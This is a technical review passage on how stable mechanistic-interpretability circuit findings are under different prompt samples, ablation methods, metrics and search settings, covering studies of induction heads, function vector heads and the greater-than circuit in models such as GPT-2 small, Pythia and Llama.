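Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much EAP-IG's circuits depend on the sample of prompts, using three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The circuits had an average overlap of 0.561 when they redrew the prompts 100 times from the same dataset, allowing repeats, compared with 0.790 for newly generated prompts and 0.799 for paraphrases. Redrawing with repeats leaves out about a third of the original prompts each time, which may explain the lower overlap. The researchers tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum overlap for calling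 a circuit stable.

Some of this variation comes from the model. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of patching an edge varied across prompts, with a standard deviation of about half its mean. Edge attribution patching (EAP) added error, and the standard deviation of its estimates often exceeded their mean.

Méloux and colleagues also report overlaps below 0.1 between circuits found with different settings in the instruction-tuned Llama model, but these figures need careful interpretation. On the task with spans of years, taking replacement values from corrupted prompts instead of means gave an overlap of 0.571. The circuits had 16 and 28 edges, so the larger one contained all of the smaller one. The overlap fell to 0.086 only when the researchers also combined the scores by their median instead of their sum. On IOI, two ways of estimating the gradient gave an overlap of 0.071, which is one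 shared edge out of 14. Both IOI circuits disagreed with the full model on 69% of prompts, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much faithful circuits vary.

Arbitrary details of a search can also affect which circuit it finds. ACDC tests the heads in each layer in numerical order, although the numbering has no meaning. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) changed only this order and repeated the search for IOI in GPT-2 small with the same threshold.

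| Replacement | Average edges per circuit | Edges in every circuit | Edges in at least one circuit | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resample | 353 | 174 | 608 | 90.75% |
| Zero | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 | 87.5% |

About half of a typical circuit appeared regardless of the order with resample ablation, compared with only about 14% with zero ablation. ACDC's handling of redundant inputs at OR gates would produce this sensitivity to order. Zero ablation also removes constant contributions, which probably explains why so many more edges passed the same threshold.

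EAP doesn't test edges one after another, but its circuits still depended on the names in the prompts. When Chen and colleagues changed only the names, EAP's circuits overlapped less as more edges were kept. Random sets of edges would overlap more as they grew, so the drop suggests that the top-ranked edges were the most stable.

The metric also affected how much circuits from different runs overlapped. Edge Pruning uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep. Its lowest overlap between IOI runs was 0.340 when it had to match the full model's output distribution, but 0.064 when it only had to produce the right name. Many more sets of edges can produce the right name than can reproduce the whole distribution.

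*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, which covers six tasks in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, reports the largest disagreement between methods. It compares EAP-IG with relevance patching, which also multiplies a change in activation by a gradient but calculates the gradient differently. For the same task, the two methods' circuits of heads and MLP layers overlapped by 0.23 on average. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, so changing the method changed the components in the circuit more than changing the task did.

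### Different edges that do the same job

Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits with different edges also compute different things. They used a copying task, in which the model reads a sequence such as A B C D … A B C and should output D. They drew the tokens for each prompt from one of four frequency bands, or from a mixture that served as a control. The copying rule was the same in all five conditions. They ran ACDC on three sets of prompts per condition in each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave the 75 circuits.

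The frequency band only slightly affected which edges ACDC kept. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from different bands overlapped by 0.366 on average, compared with 0.385 for circuits from the same band. A researcher who extracted one circuit per band would have seen large differences and could have concluded that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

To check for specialisation, Makou and colleagues started with the edges that ACDC had found in all five conditions. They added the edges found in only one band, then measured accuracy on that band and on the others. In Pythia-1.4b, the added edges seemed specific to one band but helped nearly as much on the others, raising accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and by 73.3 points elsewhere. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by 1 point.

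The edges common to all five conditions recovered only 14–71% of the full circuits' accuracy, with the lowest share in the largest model. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. Requiring an edge to appear in every circuit can therefore make the shared part look much smaller than it is, because different searches may find different edges that do the same job.

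To check that their method could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The model had to copy from the prompt when given one cue and answer from a memorised table when given another. Direct ablations in six models confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the table on MLP layers. The circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.211, compared with 0.789 for repeated searches on one rule, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can thus detect a sharp division between components, but it might miss a subtler one. ACDC also kept or removed each edge at all token positions together, so the study can't rule out that different bands use the same edge at different positions.

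Another of their tests is weaker evidence than it appears. In models above 70 million parameters, Makou and colleagues copied the final token's state from one prompt into another, and the output followed the first prompt at least 94% of the time. It made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band. But they report this figure for the layer where patching worked best, usually near the end of the model. By then the state may already contain the answer, however the model computed it.

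A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave a similar result. Edges specific to one band retained 94–99% of their benefit on other bands, and circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as circuits from repeated searches on the same band.

### Was the small advantage an artefact of resampling?

Edges specific to a band helped their own band slightly more than the others. This advantage was statistically significant in all five models under resample ablation, so Makou and colleagues repeated the test with zero and mean ablation. Each cell gives the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, first on the edges' own band and then on the other bands.

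| Model | Resample | Zero | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 12.2 / 9.9 | −11.5 / −12.7 | 11.5 / 9.9 |
| Pythia-160m | 30.4 / 28.2 | 12.7 / 12.7 | 40.1 / 38.6 |
| Pythia-410m | 45.0 / 43.4 | 0.1 / 0.2 | 36.1 / 29.3 |
| Pythia-1b | 51.3 / 48.5 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 42.7 / 35.8 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 75.6 / 73.3 | 0.4 / 0.3 | 14.1 / 9.3 |

The advantage vanished or reversed in most models under zero ablation, and it was not significant in any model under mean ablation. Makou and colleagues conclude that the advantage came from resampling rather than from specialised computation.

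The table supports this conclusion less firmly than the paper suggests. Zero ablation damaged the three largest models so badly that the added edges hardly helped on any band, so no advantage could appear. In Pythia-70m the added edges made performance worse. Only Pythia-160m still gained substantially from the added edges, and in that model the advantage did disappear. Under mean ablation, the estimated advantage in the three largest models was 5 to 7 points, larger than under resampling but too variable to be significant.

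Makou and colleagues are more cautious about subject–verb agreement, where one model had a significant advantage under resampling but not under the other two methods. They compared the methods directly, found no significant difference, and warn that two interventions do not necessarily disagree when a result is significant under only one of them. The same warning applies to copying. The size of the benefit on other bands is a better argument against specialisation. It was at least 81% of the benefit on the edges' own band under resampling and at least 66% under mean ablation.

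### Scoring whole components instead of edges

Researchers often keep a component's entire output if a search selected any of its edges. Makou and colleagues call this source-level evaluation and compare it with keeping only the selected edges.

They scored the edges common to all five conditions both ways. Accuracy was 12–62%, depending on the model, with only those edges intact, and 51–99% with every outgoing edge of the same components intact. The increase was 22 points in Pythia-70m and 85 points in Pythia-1.4b. An incomplete circuit could therefore look almost faithful because the test restored edges the search had left out.

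The 85-point figure applies to this reduced core. The full circuits already did well with only their selected edges, so their scores had less room to rise. Scoring whole components can also lower a circuit's score, as in Miller and colleagues' re-test, where the published IOI circuit scored lower with whole heads than with edges.

### One mechanism or many?

Chen and colleagues draw almost the opposite conclusion from similar evidence. They searched for IOI circuits that work when every other edge is set to zero, and penalised each new search for reusing edges from earlier circuits. Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, chose the right name on every prompt but shared only 96 edges. Random sets of those sizes would share about 46. The researchers argue that GPT-2 small contains many mechanisms for the task, all active during normal operation.

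However, the two circuits are not independent copies. Removing either one from the full model lowered accuracy to about 46%, roughly chance for a choice between two names, even though the remaining model still contained all but 96 edges of the other circuit. Either the shared edges are essential, or each circuit works only when the rest of the model is switched off. The training objective encouraged this result by rewarding circuits whose removal destroyed performance.

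The smallest circuit they found gives another reason to doubt that a circuit that can do the task must be part of how the model normally does it. It has three edges, which run from the token embeddings to the first MLP layer, from that layer to the value input of head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output. With everything else set to zero, this circuit scored the right name above the wrong one on 86.7% of prompts.

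Head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which lowers the score of the name it attends to. The three-edge circuit cuts off the inputs that determine where the head attends, so it should attend equally to every position. It would then lower the score of "John" twice, because that name appears twice, and the score of "Mary" once. If this explanation is right, the isolated circuit finds the answer by counting names, using a head that lowers the right answer's score in the intact model.

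Chen and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that circuits with little overlap must exist. If the final output is approximately a sum of many contributions, different subsets can add up to nearly the same total, just as 5 + 2 and 4 + 3 both make 7. The proof explains why searches can return many lists of edges, but it doesn't show that the lists correspond to different algorithms, since the subsets may be parts of one larger sum.

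Makou and colleagues say circuits could vary because the search is unstable, because several minimal circuits do the same job, or because the model itself has several independent pathways. They find direct support for the first two explanations but say their results can't establish the third, because that would require ablating several circuits selectively.

### What overlap can and can't support

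Circuits with similar components can also implement different mechanisms. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that EAP-IG's circuits for unrelated tasks, such as addition and science questions, shared many of their components. Ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more, on average, than ablating another task's circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers. These layers may do general work that every task needs, so finding them in the addition circuit explains little about how the model adds numbers.

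Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were much more specific to their tasks. Ablating a task's own circuit did 29.4 points more damage than ablating another task's. But the neurons varied between examples, and those that recurred in at least half the examples typically made up only about 4% of each example's circuit.

These conclusions held when the paper used mean ablation instead of zero ablation. The average difference between a task's own circuit and the others became 1.6 points for whole components and 36.1 points for neurons. For whole components, the accuracy losses under the two ablations correlated at 0.97. The paper changed only how it tested the circuits, not how it found them, so this check doesn't resolve the disagreement between the two attribution methods.

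To make a list of components more reliable, Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search at least three times on separate samples and keeping the edges that appear in most of the results. Repeating one method can't correct its bias, so a list meant to describe the model should also hold up when the attribution method and replacement value change.

A claim about mechanism needs evidence of what the components compute. To claim that a model uses two mechanisms, a researcher should show that each circuit fails where the other works, as in the task with two cues. To claim that it uses one, the researcher has to show that both circuits give the right answers and that changing the information the proposed algorithm relies on changes the output as predicted. Right answers alone are not enough, because several algorithms could produce them in the XOR network. Wang and colleagues made such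 a change for IOI. They reversed the position signal from the S-inhibition heads, and the model began to favour the wrong name.

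## Which circuit findings held up when the intervention changed?

A circuit finding holds up if researchers find the same components, with the same role and an effect of similar size, under at least two replacement values or two metrics. Repeating one method on another model doesn't meet this standard, because an error that comes from the method will recur. A second test also doesn't meet it if the same head appears but its effect has the opposite sign, as happened with noise for head 0.10 in the IOI circuit.

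A few findings from the earlier cases came close to holding up across interventions. Nearly every search for the IOI circuit found name mover 9.9, the trained position direction in the residual stream agreed with one computed from gradients, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reached the same conclusions with zero and mean ablation. Induction heads allow a fuller check because several groups have ablated them in models of very different sizes.

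### How an induction head completes a pattern

After a sequence A B … A, an induction head raises the score of B. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, explain this with two heads in different layers:

1. At the position of B, a previous-token head copies information about the token before it. The residual stream there now records that A came before.
2. At the second A, the induction head searches for a position whose previous token matches the current one. It finds B, attends to it and raises its logit.

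The rule doesn't depend on what A and B are, so the head can apply it to sequences that never occurred in training. The rule can also mislead the model. At the start of a Harry Potter book, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" first appears. Models got worse at predicting "Potter" there once induction heads had formed, because they gave too much probability to another "Dursley".

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that came after the previous occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must raise that token's logit (copying). An experimenter can check both without ablating anything. In small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues could also derive the behaviour from the weights.

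There is also evidence in GPT-2 of a second mechanism for induction heads, in which an earlier head finds the previous A and copies its position to the second A. The induction head then attends to the position after the copied one. The behavioural test alone therefore doesn't establish which mechanism a head uses.

### The original evidence from small models

In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later ones. Researchers measure it either by few-shot accuracy, which is how well the model does a task after seeing a few solved examples in the prompt, or by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Olsson and colleagues mainly used the second measure.

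In models with more than one layer, this gap grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, during the short period when induction heads formed. The gap never jumped like this in one-layer models, which can't link two heads in sequence.

Olsson and colleagues then changed the architecture so that one layer could do the matching. They replaced each attention key, which queries are matched against, with a mixture of the keys at two neighbouring positions:

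new key at j = s · (key at j) + (1 − s) · (key at j − 1)

where the model learns s, a number between 0 and 1, for each head. With this change, one-layer models did make the jump, and two-layer models made it earlier than before. The experiment inserts no replacement value into a trained network, so it avoids the usual objections to ablation. It shows that induction is enough to produce a large improvement in a small model, though a large model could have other mechanisms as well.

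Olsson and colleagues ran ablations on models of one to six layers, which Li and Janson classify as zero ablation. In the attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. In small models with MLP layers, they considered the evidence strong that induction heads contribute, but only suggestive that these heads are the main mechanism. One induction head in a six-layer model had the opposite effect on the score, which they couldn't explain. They ran no ablations on their largest models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, so their evidence for those models was correlational.

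### Ablation with the attention patterns held fixed

Olsson and colleagues used two forms of ablation. In a full ablation, they removed a head's output and let the rest of the model recompute. In the other, they first recorded every head's attention pattern in an ordinary run, then removed the chosen head's output while forcing all heads to keep those patterns.

Suppose the previous-token head lets the induction head give 90% of its attention to B, and the induction head adds 5 times that share to B's logit. Without the previous-token head, the induction head spreads its attention evenly over 50 positions.

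| What the experimenter removes | Attention on B | Added to B's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 4.5 |
| Previous-token head, full ablation | 2% | 0.1 |
| Previous-token head, patterns fixed | 90% | 4.5 |
| Induction head, either form | – | 0 |

The full ablation detects both heads. Ablation with fixed attention patterns detects the head that writes the answer but misses the previous-token head, because all that head does in this example is determine where the other one attends.

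One advantage of fixed attention patterns is that later heads can't compensate by attending elsewhere, so in an attention-only model the heads' contributions are nearly additive. The final LayerNorm can still rescale the remaining contributions, and Olsson and colleagues warn that this may hide the importance of heads that do similar things.

### Do larger models need induction heads for few-shot tasks?

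The most direct check of the replacement value comes from Crosbie and Shutova's *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024). They scored every head in Llama-3-8B (1,024 heads) and InternLM2-20B (2,304 heads) for prefix matching on random tokens, then ablated the top 1% or 3%.

In three of their tasks, the model labels a string of letters "Foo" if it follows a pattern and "Bar" if it doesn't. The pattern is ABAB in the repetition task, ABBB in the recursion task and a mirrored string such as GLOLG in the centre-embedding task. The labels are arbitrary, so the model has to learn them from the examples in the prompt. The table gives accuracy after ten examples, with 1% of heads ablated. Chance accuracy is 50%.

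| Model and task | Full model | Induction heads, mean | Induction heads, zero | Random heads, mean | Random heads, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 59.5 | 85.9 | 90.3 |
| Llama, recursion | 91.5 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 86.5 | 91.5 |
| Llama, centre-embedding | 80.4 | 53.0 | 53.1 | 74.6 | 81.6 |
| InternLM2, repetition | 88.1 | 73.4 | 73.2 | 86.9 | 87.8 |
| InternLM2, recursion | 88.5 | 70.3 | 70.6 | 87.1 | 87.7 |
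| InternLM2, centre-embedding | 75.3 | 60.1 | 60.3 | 74.3 | 74.9 |

The finding about induction heads holds up well by the standard above. The results of removing these heads differ by at most 1.8 points between the two replacement values, and removing random heads does far less damage.

Some of the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Accuracy can't fall much below 50% on these tasks, so two ablations that nearly destroy performance will score similarly. This may explain the match for centre-embedding in Llama, but not the matches in InternLM2, where accuracy stayed well above chance.

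Crosbie and Shutova's choice of reference text also made mean ablation more like zero ablation. They averaged each head's output over ordinary English text. Unlike an average over task prompts, this average mostly doesn't preserve the task's format, so mean ablation removes nearly as much as zero ablation does.

The results of mean and zero ablation differed more on another pair of tasks, which required the model to sort pairs of words by category, such as a fruit with an animal or a piece of furniture with a profession. Ablating 3% of heads in Llama lowered accuracy from 99.4% to 69.4% and 67.2% under mean ablation, but only to 79.2% and 77.2% under zero ablation. Ablating random heads left accuracy above 97% in every case. The heads mattered under both methods, but mean ablation lowered accuracy by about ten points more.

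Crosbie and Shutova also used different controls for the two ablations. For mean ablation, they drew the random heads from the same layers as the induction heads, while for zero ablation they drew them from any layer except the last. The mean-ablation control is stricter because it separates the effect of a head's role from the effect of its depth.

They also tried blocking only the attention that induction would produce, leaving the rest of each head working. On the letter tasks, this stopped the heads from attending to tokens that had followed earlier labels, line breaks and colons. Blocking this attention in 1% of heads lowered accuracy on the repetition task by 26.0 points in Llama and 16.0 in InternLM2, compared with 31.6 and 14.7 for mean ablation. This supports the claim about the heads' role, because the intervention disables only one attention pattern.

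Blocking 3% of heads in InternLM2 reduced accuracy on repetition to 61.2%, compared with 72.5% when the heads were removed by mean ablation and 68.7% when they were removed by zero ablation. Crosbie and Shutova conclude that the heads depend on their usual pattern. The extra damage might also occur because a blocked head still has to attend somewhere and so adds information from the wrong tokens, which would be a form of what Li and Janson call spoofing.

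Smaller tests gave similar results. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) used zero ablation on synthetic sequences. Without their induction heads, models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted tokens at chance level, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than before. Ablating the same number of other heads made little difference.

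### Where the few-shot claim weakens

On ordinary language tasks, the effect of ablating induction heads depends heavily on the labels. Given ten examples, Llama judged the sentiment of film reviews correctly 94.6% of the time when the labels were "Positive" and "Negative". Ablating the 1% of heads with the highest induction scores lowered this to 92.5% with mean ablation and 92.9% with zero ablation. When Crosbie and Shutova replaced the labels with "Foo" and "Bar", the same ablations lowered accuracy from 94.0% to 70.7% and 72.8%, respectively.

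A model can label a review "Positive" without any examples, but it needs the prompt to learn what "Foo" means, so the heads seem to matter most when the model has to work out what the labels mean. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, mean-ablating them in Llama lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, compared with 2.5 points for random heads.

Crosbie and Shutova summarise these results as percentages, which can make a small effect look large. They define the benefit of in-context learning as accuracy with ten examples minus accuracy with none, and report that ablation reduced this benefit by 113% for film reviews. But the full model gained only 2.2 points from the examples, so the reduction was about 2.5 points. On another task, recognising sentences that express opinions, the examples had raised accuracy by 22 points, so a 64% reduction was a much larger loss of about 14 points.

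Olsson and colleagues measured loss across long texts in small models, while Crosbie and Shutova measured accuracy on short tasks in larger ones. Their results are compatible, but because of these differences, Crosbie and Shutova didn't re-test Olsson and colleagues' claim that induction heads produce most of the fall in loss.

### Function vector heads and the problem of overlap

A head with a high induction score could help few-shot learning by doing something other than induction, so the score doesn't show that induction is why the head is important.

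The main alternative is a function vector head, which is thought to encode the task that the examples demonstrate. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) describes the usual way to find these heads. The clean prompt might pair "hot" with "cold" and "big" with "small", then end with "clean", for which the right answer is "dirty". The corrupted prompt keeps the answers in the examples but replaces the first words, so that "house" goes with "cold" and "eagle" with "small", and the examples no longer demonstrate opposites. The experimenter then denoises one head at a time, using its average output over clean prompts, and measures how much the probability of "dirty" rises. Averaged over many prompts and tasks, the effect is close to zero for most heads and large for a few. The function vector is the sum of those few heads' outputs.

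In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads in twelve language models. Heads' induction and function vector scores are correlated, so ablating the heads with the highest induction scores may also remove some of the strongest function vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads but spared the top function vector heads, few-shot accuracy fell much less than when they ablated induction heads without this restriction. Ablating function vector heads reduced accuracy more, especially in larger models, and Yin and Steinhardt concluded that few-shot learning depends primarily on those heads.

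As a hypothetical example, suppose that ablating ten induction heads lowers accuracy by 30 points, and that three of the ten also have high function vector scores. If ablating the other seven lowers accuracy by only 4 points, most of the original effect depended on the three heads that belong to both groups. Researchers can't discover this by ablating all ten, whatever replacement values they try. Crosbie and Shutova's results are stable under mean and zero ablation, but both methods remove the same set of heads.

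Blocking attention doesn't fully separate the two explanations either. On the letter tasks, it stopped the chosen heads from attending to the labels of earlier examples when the model was about to answer. That would remove the input both to a head that copied one of those labels and to a head that used them to infer the task.

The experiment also leaves open whether induction contributes to how the function vector heads work, because it spared those heads. The three heads in the example still do prefix matching, and they might use it to gather the information from which they encode the task. The experiment does show that a high induction score is not enough to make a head important for few-shot learning.

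Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function vector heads begin as induction heads during training, which could help explain why in-context learning improved just as induction heads formed. Olsson and colleagues had recognised a similar possibility. The alternative they considered most compelling was that other mechanisms combining several heads form during the same period and account for more of the improvement in large models.

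### How well do function vector heads hold up?

Function vector heads still looked important when the intervention changed. Researchers usually find these heads by denoising with average activations. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) then removed them with zero ablation. They tested 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, giving each model three solved examples and then a sequence such as AAABAAA, which should continue with B.

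Pinier and colleagues removed heads in order of their function vector scores and compared the damage with the damage from removing the same number of random heads. The gap was largest, at 42.6 percentage points, when they had removed 12.5% of heads. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing 125 of the 5,120 heads lowered accuracy from 71.5% to below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

With 800 heads removed, accuracy was zero. Random guessing would have scored 25%, so the model was probably no longer choosing sensibly among the options. Removing 800 random heads also brought accuracy below 50%. Zero ablation can therefore do a lot of general damage at that scale, which is why the random comparison matters.

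In 16 of the models, Pinier and colleagues estimated the patching scores from gradients to save compute. They checked this shortcut in Llama-3.1-70B, where it found 95% of the top 20 heads that the full procedure found, so the estimation method barely changed the list, at least in that model. But they didn't compare function vector heads with induction heads, so their results don't show which of the two explanations of few-shot learning is right.

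The evidence that these heads matter has held up better than the claim that they encode only the task. If they did, the function vector for opposites should be similar whether the examples are in English, in French or in a multiple-choice format. But Opiełka and colleagues found that vectors for the same task in open-ended and multiple-choice formats were nearly at right angles. In Llama-3.1-70B, adding a vector from French examples of opposites made the model favour French words, and adding one from multiple-choice examples raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 percentage points.

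Patching between formats still picked out the same function vector heads, but their outputs mix the task with details of the prompt. A mostly different set of heads represented the task more consistently. Of the 20 most consistent heads, between zero and four were also among the top 20 function vector heads, depending on the model.

### The greater-than circuit

Hanna, Liu and Variengien found the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small using prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", which the model should continue with a number above 45. They took replacement values from a prompt in which the first year ends in 01. Any ending above 01 is correct for that prompt, so the replacement removes the lower limit of 45 without favoring a particular wrong answer.

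Zhang and Nanda searched for the important attention heads again, first with the same replacement and then with noise on the last two digits of the first year. They scored each search with three metrics, averaged over 300 prompts. For each head, the table shows the number of metrics on which it helped the right answer and passed their threshold.

| Head | Year ending in 01 (3 metrics) | Noise (3 metrics) |
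|---|---|---|
| 7.10 | 3 | 3 |
| 9.1 | 3 | 3 |
| 6.9 | 2 | 2 |
| 8.11 | 3 | 0 |
| 10.4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5.5, 7.11, 8.8 | 0 | 2 each |
| 6.1 | 0 | 2, but harmful under the third |
| 0.9, 8.10 | 0 | 1 each |

Heads 7.10 and 9.1 passed in all six settings. Head 8.11 passed under every metric with the 01 prompt but under none with noise, although earlier studies had found it by more detailed methods. Zhang and Nanda considered the results with noise too noisy to localise the behaviour.

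The metric explains some of the differences. The probability score adds up the probabilities of all the later years, so a head can raise it just by helping the model produce a year. The 01 prompt leaves this general ability intact, but noise may damage it, in which case patching such heads would help restore it. Heads 5.5, 7.11 and 8.8 fit this explanation, because they appeared only with noise and only under probability and KL divergence.

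Their version of the logit difference adds the logits of all later years and subtracts those of all earlier ones, so unlike the usual version, it can change when every logit shifts by the same amount. For a starting year ending in 45, there are 54 later endings and 45 earlier ones, so adding 1 to every year's logit raises the score by 9 without changing which years the model prefers. The effect partly cancels across prompts with different starting years, but it could contribute to conflicts such as the one over head 6.1.

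The circuit as a whole is harder to judge. In Li and Janson's comparison, optimal ablation made it look much closer to the best available circuit than the other replacement values did, though the circuit had the smallest worst-case error in uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's adversarial tests.

By the standard above, the involvement of heads 7.10 and 9.1 holds up. Zhang and Nanda didn't test what the two heads do, and they patched only attention heads, so they didn't re-test the role of the circuit's MLP layers.

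Their search on the docstring task gave a similar result. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 passed at the last token under both corruptions and all three metrics, while several early heads appeared only under the logit difference. Heimersheim and Janiak had independently identified the same two heads as the ones that move the answer to the end of the prompt.

### Why do some findings last?

Some findings probably held up partly because their effects were large. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 usually had the largest effects in the docstring search, so they cleared the threshold even when a change of metric or corruption altered their scores. A component with a smaller effect, near the threshold, can move above or below it after a slight change. Stability across methods may therefore reflect the size of an effect more than how well researchers understand it.

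When components are redundant, the result also depends on how many the experimenter removes. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), ablating one induction head in Llama-3.1-8B hardly affected the model's ability to detect patterns, but ablating more than three effectively disabled that ability. A search that tests one head at a time could miss these heads, even though their importance as a group is easy to demonstrate. Removing a whole group doesn't always reveal its importance, since ablating all three name movers in the IOI circuit changed the output very little.

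A finding also depends less on the choice of replacement value, such as zero, when some of the evidence for it needs no ablation. For induction heads, researchers can observe attention on random tokens and, in small models, read the mechanism from the weights.

But a clear attention pattern doesn't show that a head matters for the task. In all 17 models, Pinier and colleagues found heads that attend to the one symbol in a sequence that differs from the rest. Removing these heads usually did less damage than removing random ones. In Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy was still 63.5% after 800 of them were removed.

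The greater-than prompts all share one template, so a circuit that passes several tests on them may still fail when the wording varies.

### What nobody in these studies re-tested

The ablation studies of induction and function vector heads cover different combinations of heads, models and measures.

| Study | Heads | Models | Intervention | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | Induction | 1 to 6 layers | Zero, with attention patterns recomputed or fixed | Fall in loss over a text |
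| Crosbie and Shutova | Induction | 8 and 20 billion parameters | Mean; zero; blocked attention | Few-shot accuracy |
| *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* | Induction | 0.5 to 3 billion parameters | Zero | Accuracy on synthetic sequences |
| Pinier and colleagues | Function vector | 3 to 72 billion parameters | Zero | Few-shot accuracy |

None of the four studies used resample ablation, which would keep a prompt's general format but change its examples. Only Crosbie and Shutova, among those in the table, compared two replacement values, and they tested blocked attention only on the abstract pattern tasks.

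The larger-model studies in the table measured accuracy, not loss, so they also didn't test Olsson and colleagues' claim that induction heads produce most of the fall in loss in large models. Crosbie and Shutova selected heads by prefix matching alone and didn't check the two-step wiring in the models they ablated. They say that identifying a true induction head would require verifying its mechanism.
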